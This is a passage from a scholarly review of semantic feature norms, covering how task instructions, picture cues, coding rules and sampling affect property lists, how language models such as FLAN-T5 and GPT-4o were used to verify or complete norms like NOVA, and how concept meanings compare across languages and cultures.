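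The instruction changed which properties people listed for *family*. People describing families in general named the roles in a family more often, while people describing their own said more about what it was like. "Parent" occurred 15 times in the general lists and 5 times in the personal ones, and "child" occurred 6 times in the general lists and never in the personal ones. The personal lists had more mentions of "love" (15, compared with 10) and "small" (6, compared with 2).

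The instruction probably also affects similarities between concepts. In personal lists, a smaller share of features occurred under only one concept (20%, compared with 25% in general lists, in the first study, and 24% compared with 26% in the second). A person's partner, for example, can appear under *family*, *hobbies* and *bedroom*. This overlap would tend to make different concepts look more alike, but Tanguay and colleagues did not compute those similarities.

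Asking about people in general only partly excludes personal experience. Participants in the general condition rarely wrote anything openly personal, but they reported that events from their own lives came to mind somewhere between "sometimes" and "half of the time".

### Pictures instead of words

Most norms start from written words, but Antal and de Almeida used black-and-white line drawings because people also recognise and think about objects by sight. Their hundred participants, 98 of them in the United States, took about two hours each. For every drawing, they typed a name for the object, then a broader category, then three one-word features. On average, 88% of participants gave a drawing's most common name, but only 60% gave its most common category. Asking for the category separately meant that participants did not use one of their three features on a category such as "animal". They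 also gave features that the drawings did not show, such as "yellow", which was the most common feature for the colourless drawing of a banana.

In an earlier picture study by Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2021), 566 people described colour pictures of 995 objects. Many pictures included surroundings. The one for *toy basket* showed a basket overflowing with toys, and people wrote "has toys" and "is full of toys". Antal and de Almeida object that such answers describe a particular picture and may not apply to toy baskets in general.

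They compared their norms with Hovhannisyan's and the two main word-based norms on the 157 concepts common to all four, keeping only properties that at least five people had listed. Shared properties occur in three or more of a norm's concepts, and distinctive ones occur in only one or two. The last column gives the rank correlation between each norm's pairwise similarities and those from the line drawings.

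| Norm | Cue | Properties per concept | Shared | Distinctive | Match with line-drawing similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antal and de Almeida | Line drawings | 13.8 | 10.8 | 3.0 | – |
| CSLB | Words | 16.9 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 0.66 |
| McRae | Words | 14.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 0.64 |
| Hovhannisyan | Colour pictures | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0.60 |

People who saw words produced more than twice as many distinctive properties as people who saw line drawings. Antal and de Almeida suggest that drawings lead people towards visual properties that many objects share. By the Lancaster ratings, 71% of the features in their norms were mainly visual. There is no comparable figure for words because the CSLB team did not classify its features by sense. Antal and de Almeida acknowledge that the limit of three answers may also have reduced the number of distinctive properties. The one-word rule could have had the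 same effect, since "neck" applies to far more animals than "long neck".

The common cutoff of five mentions was also not equally strict for all the norms. Five people are 5% of Antal and de Almeida's sample of a hundred but 17% of a sample of thirty. A property that 8% of people would list has a 91% chance of reaching five mentions among a hundred people but only a 9% chance among thirty. The larger sample may therefore partly offset the effect of collecting three answers per person instead of ten.

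The two picture norms resembled each other least, and the difference was statistically significant. This would be unexpected if the choice between pictures and words were the main influence on similarities. The number of properties per concept in one picture norm was also unrelated to the number in the other (a correlation of 0.01). The surroundings in Hovhannisyan's pictures may explain the low match, as Antal and de Almeida think, but so may the small number of properties left after the cutoff, which makes similarities less reliable. Separating these influences would require an experiment that varied only the cue and kept the number of answers and the processing rules the same.

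Antal and de Almeida ran an experiment that changed only the pictures, though it tested something different. For 128 of the objects, they prepared coloured versions of the original drawings, photographs of the object alone, and photographs of the object in a natural scene. A picture and a word appeared together for a fifth of a second, and people judged whether the two were related. The word was the object's name, its category, the feature people had listed most often, or a feature that about half as many people had listed. They tested 48 students with each of the three new formats and used results from an earlier experiment for the original drawings.

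| Word shown with the picture | "Yes" answers across the four formats |
|---|---|
| Name of the object | 96–98% |
| Category | 95–96% |
| Most common feature | 89–92% |
| Less common feature | 86–89% |

The differences between formats were small, and the clear ones all favoured more realistic pictures over simpler ones. Features that people had listed for line drawings therefore apply to photographs too. The result does not show that people would list the same features for photographs, because they only judged words that the researchers supplied. People could accept "woven" for the toy basket and still write about toys if they had to think of properties themselves. The test was also easy, since the unrelated words were as far off as "soap" for a pumpkin.

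### What menus and coding rules change

The effect of response format is harder to assess, because laboratories usually change several things at once. The CSLB and Hovhannisyan teams had participants choose linking words from menus, while McRae's participants wrote freely on paper. Menus can make the wording awkward, as in "do protect feet" for *booties*. It is less clear whether they change which facts people mention, since none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the menus.

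The effect of coding is easier to show, because researchers can apply different rules to the same answers. Suppose people list a long neck, spots and a tail for the giraffe, and a neck, a mane and a tail for the horse. Researchers could keep "long neck" as it is. Under their splitting rules, McRae and the CSLB team would record both "long neck" and "neck", whereas Antal and de Almeida would reduce "long-necked" to "neck".

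| Rule | Recorded for the giraffe | Similarity to the horse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the phrase | long neck, spots, tail | 0.33 |
| Split it | long neck, neck, spots, tail | 0.58 |
| Reduce it | neck, spots, tail | 0.67 |

The giraffe is twice as similar to the horse under the last rule as under the first, although the answers are the same. Real lists are longer, so one phrase would matter less, but the same rule applies to every phrase of this kind in the table.

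Tanguay and colleagues used a simpler method, based on guidelines that Buchanan and colleagues published in 2020. Software separates the answers into words, corrects the spelling and reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "beaches" becomes "beach". It then removes the name of the concept and words such as "the" and "and", and counts every remaining word as a feature. An advantage over scoring by hand is that the software applies the same rules whether a person was describing "my bedroom" or bedrooms in general. A human scorer can tell from the answers which one it was, and might count them differently.

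Counting single words loses the meaning of phrases. "Large blue bed" becomes three separate features. In the raw CSLB lists, one person wrote that a turtle is not dangerous, which this method would turn into "not" and "dangerous". Tanguay and colleagues suggest that a description may be personal because of its combination of features, such as a bed that is both large and blue. That could explain why they found no reliable difference between personal and general lists in the proportion of rare features. A word count also keeps apart synonyms that the CSLB team merged, such as "cloth" and "fabric", so two garments that people describe in different words will look less alike than they should.

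### How far laboratories agree

Despite these differences in method, norms from different laboratories have much in common. Devereux and colleagues compared the CSLB norms with McRae's on 415 shared concepts, using a cutoff of five for both and leaving out properties that only name a category. Of the 446 properties that occurred in at least three concepts in McRae's norms, 341 were also among the 598 such properties in the CSLB norms. Concepts with many properties in one set tended to have many in the other, although the correlation was only 0.35. The correlation for the number of distinctive properties was 0.50.

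The CSLB norms had more properties per concept than McRae's (14.4 against 12.2) but fewer distinctive ones (3.4 against 4.1). In each of the ten largest categories, members were also more similar to one another in the CSLB norms. Devereux and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they chose concepts with close relatives and partly because they merged synonyms more thoroughly. Both explanations concern the researchers' choices, so the greater similarity does not mean that British participants saw the members of a category as more alike.

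The two norms agreed better on the similarities between concepts than on the numbers of properties. Across the 415 concepts, the rank correlation between their pairwise similarities was 0.62. In both norms, moose grouped with buffalo and sheep with lamb, while reptiles and amphibians stood apart from the other land animals. The similarities from Antal and de Almeida's line drawings correlated with those from the two word-based norms at 0.64 and 0.66, about as well as those norms correlate with each other. Antal and de Almeida used a different set of concepts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but pictures and one-word answers made strikingly little difference.

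The way cosine similarity is calculated helps explain why similarities between concepts can stay much the same when the property lists change. When the table contains production frequencies, a property that 20 people list for each of two concepts adds 20 × 20 = 400 to the numerator, while one that five people list for each adds only 25. Common properties, such as legs and wheels, therefore have most of the influence, and a method that loses many rare properties may hardly change the overall pattern. The loss matters more when researchers test whether a model can distinguish similar concepts, such as tortoise and turtle.

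A single correlation across 415 concepts can also hide disagreement about similar concepts. Most of the 85,905 pairs combine concepts from different categories, such as a moose and a sofa, which are dissimilar in almost any sensible norm. Agreement would probably be lower within a single category, where the differences are finer. Some of the disagreement must also be chance, because both norms used only about thirty people per concept. Devereux and colleagues do not report how well two halves of their sample match, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.62 and 1 comes from the change of method.

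Agreement between laboratories is also weaker evidence when they share a method, and the CSLB team followed many of the McRae team's coding rules. Both teams asked people to write properties down, so both tables will lack properties that people seldom think to mention, and these shared omissions will count as agreement.

The correlation of 0.62 between the CSLB and McRae similarities is a useful benchmark for AI models. A model whose similarities correlate with McRae's at 0.62 is as close to them as a second set of human norms is. A human ceiling computed by splitting McRae's participants into halves would not reflect the differences between the two sets of norms, because both halves answered the same question and had their answers coded in the same way.

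## Properties people know but do not list

In the raw CSLB counts for *turtle*, three of the thirty participants wrote that it eats, three that it moves and two that it has a head. A cutoff of five participants removes all three properties, so "has a head" is blank for both *turtle* and *sofa*.

Feature norms often omit properties that people know. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, found that the CSLB participants had produced "has a mouth" for only 6 of 152 animals. A larger sample would not solve the problem. If 7% of people mention a turtle's head, about seventy people in a sample of a thousand will mention it, but a cutoff set above 7% of the sample would still remove it. An empty cell therefore can't be read as "false".

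### Why obvious properties go missing

People leave out some properties partly because of how they understand the task. McRae's team noted that participants tend to list properties that distinguish a concept from others, perhaps because they assume the researcher wants these. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. People can recognise many animals by the way they move, but there are few short phrases like "a frog jumps" to describe those movements.

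*Principled connections guide semantic feature production* offers another explanation, that people first and most often recall the properties they connect with the kind of thing itself. In its example, people readily recall that scissors cut things but tend not to mention the handles. One test for such a connection is whether people accept a sentence like "all normal cars have four wheels". But "all normal scissors have handles" sounds just as acceptable, so this test may not distinguish the properties people list from those they leave out.

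How often people list a property also depends on the rules of the task. Vieth, McMahon and de Zubicaray (2016), in *Let's Not Miss the Forest for the Trees*, cite an argument by Montefinese and colleagues that, without limits on time and the number of answers, most participants would eventually list even the least important properties, and nearly every production frequency would approach the maximum. Instructions also affect the counts. When 148 people wrote down whatever *camel* brought to mind, only 22 answered "hump". A larger share listed it when McRae's team asked specifically for features.

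Properties that people don't list may still affect their behaviour. In an experiment by Vieth and colleagues, people named pictures while ignoring a printed word. They were slower when the word named an ordinary visible part of the pictured object, such as "knee" for a camel, than when the word was unrelated. Words for distinctive parts, such as "hump", did not slow them down. Many of the ordinary parts do not appear in McRae's norms. The evidence is fairly weak. The effect appeared only when the word came 150 milliseconds before the picture, and critics objected that the overall test for a difference between the two kinds of word was not significant (p = 0.06 and 0.078, depending on the analysis).

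McRae's team saw the scarcity of very general properties as a strength, because such properties do little to help people identify an object or understand a word. They matter more when the things being compared are far apart. In the toy table of robin, penguin and salmon, suppose that nobody lists "lays eggs" for the salmon. Its row then has two entries instead of three, and it shares only swimming with the penguin:

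cos(penguin, salmon) = 1 / (√3 × √2) ≈ 0.41

With the eggs, the value was 0.67. Robin and salmon now share no listed properties, so their similarity falls from 0.33 to 0. Oddly, the table with the false blank fits common sense better, because the penguin is now closer to the robin than to the salmon. A norm can therefore match people's similarity judgements partly because of what it leaves out. However, the omission also makes a robin as similar to a hammer as it is to a salmon.

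### Asking a model about every property

The Leuven team's feature verification filled some of these gaps. However, the four raters judged animals only on properties from the animal lists and artifacts only on properties from the artifact lists, so they did not judge, for example, whether a pillow has fur.

Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2023), in *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5*, used FLAN-T5 XXL, an open language model from Google, to verify all the features. They asked it 597,670 true-or-false questions, 2,026 for each of 129 animals and 166 artifacts from the Leuven norms. They counted a property as true of a concept only if all four human raters had accepted it.

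The model accepted 76% of the properties that counted as true (the hit rate) and 10% of those that counted as false (the false-alarm rate). A standard measure called d′ combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, and FLAN-T5 reached about 2.

The model's hit rate depends on how many human raters had to say "yes" for a property to count. For animals, the rate was 48% when one rater was enough and 70% when all four had to agree. For artifacts, it rose from 51% to 81%. The model's answers did not change, so many of its apparent misses were properties on which the raters disagreed.

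Both the model and the human table contained mistakes. FLAN-T5 answered "no" when asked whether a horse has eyes, and the human table had no "yes" for a dog under "can become dirty". Suresh and colleagues also list the model's "no" to whether a rooster lays eggs as a clear failure, but the model was right, because roosters are male. Other apparent false alarms, for artifacts, included "does not lay eggs" and "doesn't have 1000 paws". These look like properties that people had listed for animals, in which case the raters probably never saw them paired with artifacts. If so, the comparison counted unasked questions as "no" answers from people.

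The team also tested the tables against triplet judgements, in which people choose which of two words is closer in meaning to a target word. The human table predicted people's choices better when both options were close to the target, while the model's table did better when both were distant. The two did equally well when one option was much closer than the other. A combined table matched the better one in each case. This pattern would be expected if people mostly leave out the general properties that connect distant things.

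### NOVA, a norm completed by models

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues then applied the idea on a larger scale in *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts* (2025; in an April 2026 issue of *Topics in Cognitive Science*), which presents a norm called NOVA. Their motivating example is "has a long neck", which most people list for giraffes and swans but for little else. When asked, however, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello also have long necks.

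Fifty online workers listed properties for 786 everyday objects, with up to 75 words per worker. They produced about 25,000 different phrases. A program merged those with nearly identical meanings, such as "is furry" and "feels furry", which left about 20,000. The team drew a random sample of about 8,200 of these, because checking all of them against every concept would have been too expensive. Even the table of sampled properties and concepts had more than 6.4 million empty cells. Five human judgements for each cell would have cost about $410,000 at the study's rates of pay.

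The team first collected human judgements to test the models on. A group of 556 workers judged 10,545 randomly chosen pairs of a concept and a property, with at least five judgements per pair. The team told workers to count a property as true if it is sometimes true, as "brown" is for a dog. People disagreed on about 40% of the pairs. Occasional dissent could produce that figure, because one dissenter in five is enough to break unanimity. If each worker departed from a shared answer 10% of the time, through carelessness or an unusual reading, 41% of pairs would show some disagreement.

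The team tested eight models on the 6,122 pairs that had unanimous answers. GPT-4o was the best single model, but it was too expensive to use for every cell. A two-step method, in which FLAN-T5 answered first and GPT-4o rechecked each "true" answer, did better than GPT-4o alone. The team used this method to fill the 6.4 million empty cells and left the human entries unchanged.

Completing the table raised the average number of properties per concept from about 20 to about 700. In the original table, 78% of properties belonged to just one concept, compared with 5% in the completed one. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people may know considerably more about these concepts than earlier norms suggest.

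Part of the contrast comes from how sparse the original table was. Fifty workers, given at most 75 words each, produced at most 3,750 lists, or fewer than five per concept, compared with thirty in the McRae and CSLB norms. GPT-4o's recheck also seems to have changed very little. FLAN-T5 answered "true" for 534,010 empty cells. Adding all of those to the human entries gives almost exactly 700 properties per concept, so either GPT-4o rejected almost none of them or 534,010 is the number that remained after the recheck.

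### Testing the completed norm on people

Adding properties does not necessarily improve a norm, since millions of true statements like "doesn't have 1000 paws" would fill the table and reveal little about how people think. Suresh and colleagues therefore tested whether the completed table predicts human similarity judgements better than the original.

Thirty-one students judged 1,424 triplets built so that the two tables disagreed. For example, the human-only table placed an accordion closer to a geyser than to a flute, while NOVA placed it closer to the flute. The majority of students agreed with NOVA on 86.2% of the triplets and with the human-only table on the other 13.8%.

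The gap would be much smaller on ordinary triplets. Suppose the two tables disagree on a fifth of all triplets and are both right on 90% of the rest. If NOVA still wins 86.2% of the disagreements, it scores 89% overall and the human-only table scores 75%. The team also picked the concepts with the largest discrepancies, which are probably the ones where the sparse table was at its worst. With thirty lists per concept, an accordion and a flute would almost certainly share several properties related to music. The experiment gives good evidence that the added properties carry information that people use, but it doesn't show how much they would improve a norm such as CSLB.

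FastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on how people use it in text, matched the majority on 60.4% of the same triplets. Learning from text therefore does not fully explain NOVA's advantage over the human-only table.

### Can a table completed by models be used to judge models?

Suresh and colleagues made NOVA for research on human memory and the brain, where the main concern about using models is accuracy. Scoring a new language model against NOVA raises a further problem. Language models learn from much the same text, so a new model may repeat the errors of FLAN-T5 and GPT-4o and gain points for them, while a model that avoided those errors would lose points.

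The team took several precautions. Every property in NOVA came from a person, so models could not add their own. Two models had to agree before a cell changed, and people supplied both the answers for the accuracy test and the triplet judgements. The triplet result in particular is not circular, because the students did not know about either table.

The precautions are weaker for individual cells. The team validated the models only on unanimous pairs because, on any other pair, either answer would agree with at least one person. That is a reasonable way to choose between models, but it leaves out the harder cases. If people would also disagree on about 42% of the empty cells, as they did in the sample, then the models filled in some 2.7 million cells of a kind they were never tested on. The models also weren't told to count "sometimes true" as true, so they may have applied a different standard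 from the human judges.

The method's d′ on the unanimous pairs was above 3, which is very good discrimination. But most possible pairs are false, so even a low false-alarm rate can add many wrong entries. The following figures show what a d′ of exactly 3 could mean if the models accept 8.3% of all cells, as they did here.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Wrong entries among those added | True properties still missing |
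|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 11% | 25% |
| 3% | 87% | 34% | 13% |
| 5% | 91% | 58% | 9% |

NOVA may do better than any of these rows. A few wrong entries would hardly affect a similarity based on 700 properties, but they matter a great deal to someone who marks a model's answers one at a time. The recheck does not improve the last column, because GPT-4o rechecked only the cells that FLAN-T5 had marked true. Cells that FLAN-T5 had wrongly marked false stayed blank.

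The 10,545 pairs that people checked are a safer standard for judging models than the completed table. The contested pairs are also useful if researchers keep the individual votes, because they can then check whether a model is least certain where people disagree.

The problem will probably grow, because more norms now come from models. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* describes a project in which GPT-4o rated the familiarity of more than 400,000 words and expressions. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.66 to 0.87, about as well as human datasets correlate with each other. Psychologists can use such ratings to choose words for an experiment, but another model's close agreement with them would be poor evidence that it resembles people.

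### Blank cells counted as "false"

Researchers testing models against ordinary norms often need examples of properties that a concept lacks. The norms contain none, so many studies have treated any property not listed for a concept as one it lacks. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) warned against this and collected new crowd judgements to obtain verified negative examples. *Feature2Vec* (2019) made a similar point, noting that many of the properties predicted by a program looked reasonable although they were not in the norm.

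*Visualizing the Obvious* (2022) still treated a property as correct for a noun only if the norm's participants had proposed it. One of its datasets, made from McRae's norms, has 509 nouns and 209 adjectives such as "tall" and "fluffy". Participants had listed 1,592 of the possible noun-adjective pairs, or 1.5%, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it was any other pair.

Misra and colleagues corrected the CSLB norms by hand for 521 of the concepts, extending each property to the other concepts it applies to. This gave 23,107 true concept-property pairs across 3,735 properties. They warn that earlier evaluations may have rewarded or penalised models wrongly.

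How much the missing entries distort a test depends on how the study picks its negative examples. Of the 152 animals, 146 had no entry for "has a mouth". If a study picked negative examples at random from the concepts, out of 521, that lacked this entry, somewhat more than a quarter would be animals. But random examples make an easy test, since almost any model can tell a zebra from a table. Careful testers therefore choose similar concepts, such as a horse for a zebra, which are the most likely to share the unlisted property. Without the repair, a harder test would have had more wrong labels.

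Misra and colleagues used the repaired table to train three language models to judge whether statements such as "a cat can fly" are true, then tested them on properties that had not occurred in training. The models scored 0.78 to 0.79 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed properties and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and always answering "true" would have scored about 0.66.

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, then used the table to build 49,280 pairs of sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". They tested whether each of 22 models gave the property a higher probability after the concept that has it. The models did well when the two concepts were very different, but accuracy fell by as much as 25 percentage points when they were similar. With the original blanks, wrong answers in the key could have caused such a drop. Correcting the blanks makes it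 much more likely that the models were at fault. The result only covers models of that period, such as BERT and GPT-2, which are much smaller than current ones.

The repair also changes what the table measures, because the new entries record what the researchers judged to be true rather than what participants wrote. The revised table is better for testing whether a model knows that horses have mouths, but it is no longer direct evidence of what ordinary people have in mind when they think of a horse.

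### Production frequencies read as probabilities

A related mistake is to treat the number of people who listed a property as a measure of how many believe it. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (2020) interprets the production frequencies in the CSLB norms this way. Only a tenth of participants listed eating as a property of turtles, though presumably almost all of them knew that turtles eat.

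Production frequency doesn't measure how many members of a kind have a property. People might list a property that all dolphins have as often as one that only some have. For this reason, *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021), which tests whether a language model knows how common a property is within a kind, uses quantity annotations that Herbelot and Vecchi added to McRae's norms.

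A recent study of stereotypes shows what can happen when researchers turn the counts into probabilities. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, wanted to check that their measure of bias in language models captures real associations. They took 12 pairs of opposite properties from McRae's norms, such as "hot" and "cold", and compared the models' preferences with human ones. With f for production frequency, A and B for the two opposites and ε for a small constant, they defined the human preference for A as

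q = (f(A) + ε) / (f(A) + f(B) + ε)

Nearly all the human scores were close to 0 or 1, because people who describe an oven as hot seldom add that it is cold. The formula gives 1 whether thirty people listed "hot" or only five did, as long as nobody listed "cold", so the score cannot establish Stepanova and colleagues' explanation that people universally associate ovens with heat. McRae's cutoff, which drops properties listed by fewer than five people, pushes more scores to 0 or 1. If five people call something cool and four call it warm, the raw counts give "cool" a score of about 0.56, but the published table omits "warm" and the score becomes 1.

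The models spread their probability over both "The oven is hot" and "The oven is cold", which is sensible, since an oven is cold for most of the day. Stepanova and colleagues did not count this as a mismatch, because they reduced the human scores to yes-or-no labels and tested only whether a model ranks the things people called hot above those they called cold. Across nine models, the rankings were generally good but less reliable for "warm" and "cool", where the list consisted mostly of things such as coats, robes and pyjamas. The researchers note that the right order isn't obvious to people either. A ranking test suits the data much better than comparing the probabilities would.

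### What norms predict well

Despite these omissions, norms predict a good deal of human behaviour. People generally judge concepts that share many listed properties, such as lions and tigers, to be similar. In the FLAN-T5 study, the human-verified table was the better guide for the close comparisons where distinctive properties matter most. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis also found in the 1970s that people consider the most typical members of a category to be those that share the most listed properties with the other members.

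Norms also predict how quickly people respond. Vieth and colleagues are otherwise sceptical of production frequency, but they acknowledge that it affects how long people take to decide whether a property is true of a concept. The classic experiments compared properties that more than half of the participants had listed with properties that far fewer had listed. People also tend to name pictures faster and more accurately when the object has many listed properties.

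These successes are compatible with the gaps because response times and property listing both depend on how easily a property comes to mind. The absence of "has a head" from the list for turtles is a fairly good sign that people do not think of the head first, but it is poor evidence of what they believe about turtles. A model that reproduces the pattern of production frequencies has therefore matched what people tend to mention, but it could still be wrong about many properties that nobody lists.

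Brain researchers have also used the properties listed in norms to classify patterns of brain activity and to follow how the brain processes an object's meaning over time, as Devereux and colleagues describe. One common method is to record brain activity while people look at objects or read their names, then test whether a program can recover each object's row in the norm table from the recordings. Suresh and colleagues argue that such studies may have underestimated how much the brain represents, because a program can recover only the properties in the table.

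## Comparisons across languages, cultures and sensory experience

Most of the norms that researchers use to test models come from students and online workers in a few wealthy countries. If other people would have given different answers, how closely a model matches the norms depends partly on who took part.

### Who takes part

English is the most common language for feature norms, but Antal and de Almeida also list norms in Dutch, German, Italian, Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese and Finnish, and others from children, older adults and blind people. Norms in a new language don't necessarily come from very different kinds of participants. Kivisaari, Hultén and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic feature norms*, recruited 233 people for the Finnish norm through social media and university students' mailing lists. On average, the participants were 25 years old and had 14 years of education.

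Medin and Atran argue in *The Native Mind* that findings from students often fail to generalise to other people, partly because students have so little experience of plants and animals. They and a third colleague observe in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* that practical knowledge of nature has declined sharply in the cultures where biology has advanced most.

Students also respond differently to the tasks themselves. *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, by Medin, Ross and colleagues, reports that people other than undergraduates usually reply "similar in what respects?" when asked to sort living things by similarity, and that their groups vary widely from person to person. Many comparisons between people and models use similarity judgements, so they depend on a question that seems to work best with students.

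Researchers sometimes apply an English norm to other languages. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* measures word meanings in many languages by how close they are to feature words such as "red". The features came mainly from native English speakers, and Google's translation service translated them into the other languages, except Bashkir, Breton and Sakha, which the researchers left out of this analysis for lack of resources. This method can show that two languages differ on a property English speakers listed, but it can't reveal a property that matters to speakers of another language if English speakers never mentioned it.

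### The same concepts in Finnish and English

Kivisaari and colleagues compared their Finnish norm with two English ones, the British CSLB norms and an American set by Vinson and Vigliocco, on 98 concrete nouns that all three contain. They trained a program on 97 of the nouns to convert one norm's features into another's. They then used it to convert the features of the remaining noun and checked which of the 98 nouns in the second norm was closest to the result. They repeated this for every noun and in both directions. Random guessing would pick the right noun about 1% of the time and the right category, out of eleven, about 9% of the time.

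| Norms compared | Right noun out of 98, in each direction | Right category, in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| British and American English | 8 and 10 | 85% and 88% |
| Finnish and British English | 11 and 13 | 81% and 83% |
| Finnish and American English | 9 and 18 | 91% and 90% |

Converting between Finnish and English norms worked about as well as converting between two sets of English norms from different laboratories. *Core features* (Vivas, Montefinese and colleagues, 2020) compared the most salient features of concrete concepts in Italian, Spanish and English and found them fairly stable overall, with some differences between the languages. Suresh and colleagues also found a close match between Dutch and American data.

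The conversion test is lenient, however, because the program can give any feature in one norm any weight in predicting a feature in the other. Two norms can therefore pass even if people listed quite different things, as long as the differences are systematic. A more direct comparison uses the pairwise similarities within each norm. On that measure, the two English norms agreed with each other more closely than either did with the Finnish one, but Kivisaari and colleagues did not test whether the gap could be due to chance.

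The choice of words also favours agreement. The team left out words without a clear translation and, when adding words to the Finnish norm, avoided politically or emotionally charged ones such as "love". One might expect groups to differ on these words. The norm does include 99 abstract words, and the features for *democracy* include "Finnish". Most people outside Finland would miss that feature, as would a model that described democracy without mentioning Finland.

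The abstract words had no English norm to compare with, so the team used word2vec, which, like FastText, represents words as lists of numbers learned from text. Similarities between words in the Finnish norm correlated at 0.32 with those from Finnish text and at 0.22 with those from English text. The Finnish and English text similarities correlated with each other at 0.47. The change of language may explain some of the drop from 0.32 to 0.22, but the two collections of text also differed in size and source.

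Languages also differ in how easily researchers can turn answers into features. Finnish expresses much of its grammar through word endings, so the researchers building the Finnish norms could not separate "has" or "does" from the rest of an answer as the CSLB team had done. They counted each dictionary form as a feature instead. Their norms have about 21 features per concept, compared with 14 in the CSLB norms. This difference is weak evidence about how much Finns know, partly because participants were given fifteen blank fields and a set of prompting questions, and were asked to imagine explaining the word to a child.

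### How closely word meanings align in 41 languages

Feature norms exist for too few languages to show how much meanings vary around the world. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) used text instead in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. They represented words for 1,010 meanings, including *dog* and *seven*, in 41 languages. Each word's embedding, a list of numbers like those word2vec produces, was based on the Wikipedia in that language.

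To compare a word across two languages, the researchers found the hundred words closest to it in the first language and measured their similarity to it. They then measured how similar the translations of those words are to the word's own translation in the second language, and correlated the two sets of similarities. For example, the nearest neighbours of English "beautiful" include "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French translations of these three words have similarities to "beau" of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The correlation across these three pairs alone is about 0.16, so for these words, similarity to "beautiful" is a poor guide to similarity to "beau". The researchers repeated the process starting from the second language and averaged the two correlations to get the word's alignment.

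Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with scores for the top words between 0.49 and 0.84. Words for natural kinds, common actions and artifacts aligned much less well:

| Word | Average alignment between languages |
|---|---|
| food | 0.42 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather | 0.12 |
| branch | 0.12 |

These scores need a baseline, because even two collections of text in the same language produce different embeddings. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with English, using different texts, the average alignment was 0.53, so the score for *dog* is quite high by comparison. The baseline ranged from 0.98 for *thirty* to 0 for *rustle*, so the low score for *feather* could mean that people write about feathers differently in different languages or that the method works badly for that word even within one language.

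Scores for single words are also noisy. Across 201 pairs of Dutch and English words, alignment correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the translations are. With averages for each domain, such as animals or kinship, the correlation rose to 0.60. The ranking of domains is therefore more reliable than the score for any one word.

Most importantly, languages aligned better when their speakers had more similar cultures, which noise alone would not explain. The team measured culture by 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how people get their food and how they organise marriage. The relationship remained after they controlled for geography and the history of the languages. It was strongest for words about food and drink, time, animals and the body, but the team found no reliable relationship for words about emotion or basic actions. They got similar results using film subtitles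 instead of Wikipedia, so the findings do not depend on what encyclopaedias cover.

These findings depend on how one measures meaning. Earlier researchers compared languages by which meanings share a word, as "seven" and "week" do in Hungarian, and found no sign of cultural influence. Thompson and colleagues also found none when they used that measure. They prefer their own measure because it better predicts people's ratings of translations.

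Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between alignment and concreteness, but a later study, *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023), found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones across 35 languages. Both studies found that meanings vary with cultural distance. If Lewis and colleagues are right, the concrete nouns that fill most feature norms make human groups look more alike than a broader vocabulary would.

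All of this evidence is about how people use words in text. Thompson and colleagues note that it leaves out what people learn about dogs from living with them. People in two cultures could write about feathers in different contexts and still agree that feathers are light and grow on birds.

### Fieldwork on the same animals

Fieldworkers can ask different groups directly about the same living things. In a 1997 study, López, Atran and colleagues had American undergraduates and Itza' Maya in Guatemala sort mammals. Medin, Ross and colleagues recount that both groups' categories corresponded fairly well to scientific ones, with correlations of about 0.5. The students relied heavily on size, while the Itza' used a wider range of physical and ecological criteria. The groups also reasoned differently about which mammals are likely to share a property.

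The Itza' hunt and farm in the forest and know far more about its animals than the students do, so these differences may not be cultural. Medin and Atran add that the groups also differed in age, education, literacy and language. The Itza' participants were not typical of the Itza' either, since they were elders who spoke Itza' Maya, a dying language, while most Itza' mainly speak Spanish. The comparison shows that students' answers are not universal, but it doesn't show why the groups differ.

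Medin, Ross and colleagues therefore studied two cultures in Wisconsin with similar expertise: Menominee people on their reservation and European Americans, whom they call the majority culture, in the neighboring county. Both groups fish the same kinds of waters for mostly the same species with mostly the same methods. The sixteen experts from each group had fished for about forty years on average.

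Each expert sorted the names of 44 local fish into groups that "go together by nature" and explained the groups. The sortings had a lot in common, and a single shared pattern accounted for 57% of the variation among the 32 people. The explanations differed much more:

| Kind of reason | Menominee experts | Majority-culture experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biological family or appearance ("bass family") | 33% | 62% |
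| Habitat and ecology ("river fish") | 40% | 6% |
| Human purposes ("garbage fish") | 27% | 32% |

The Menominee experts tended to place trout near other river fish, and the majority-culture experts placed them near other desirable game fish. Yet the two groups' sortings correlated almost equally with scientific classification, at 0.60 and 0.62. A researcher who compared each group only with scientific classification would have concluded that the two groups think about fish in much the same way.

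In another experiment, fifteen experts from each group went through 21 fish species two at a time and described how each affects the other. They considered 420 possible relations in about an hour. Menominee experts reported 62% of these relations and majority-culture experts reported 46%. Both groups knew equally well which fish eat which. The difference came largely from relations that run both ways. For instance, majority-culture experts would say that northern pike eat walleyes without adding that a large walleye may eat a small pike.

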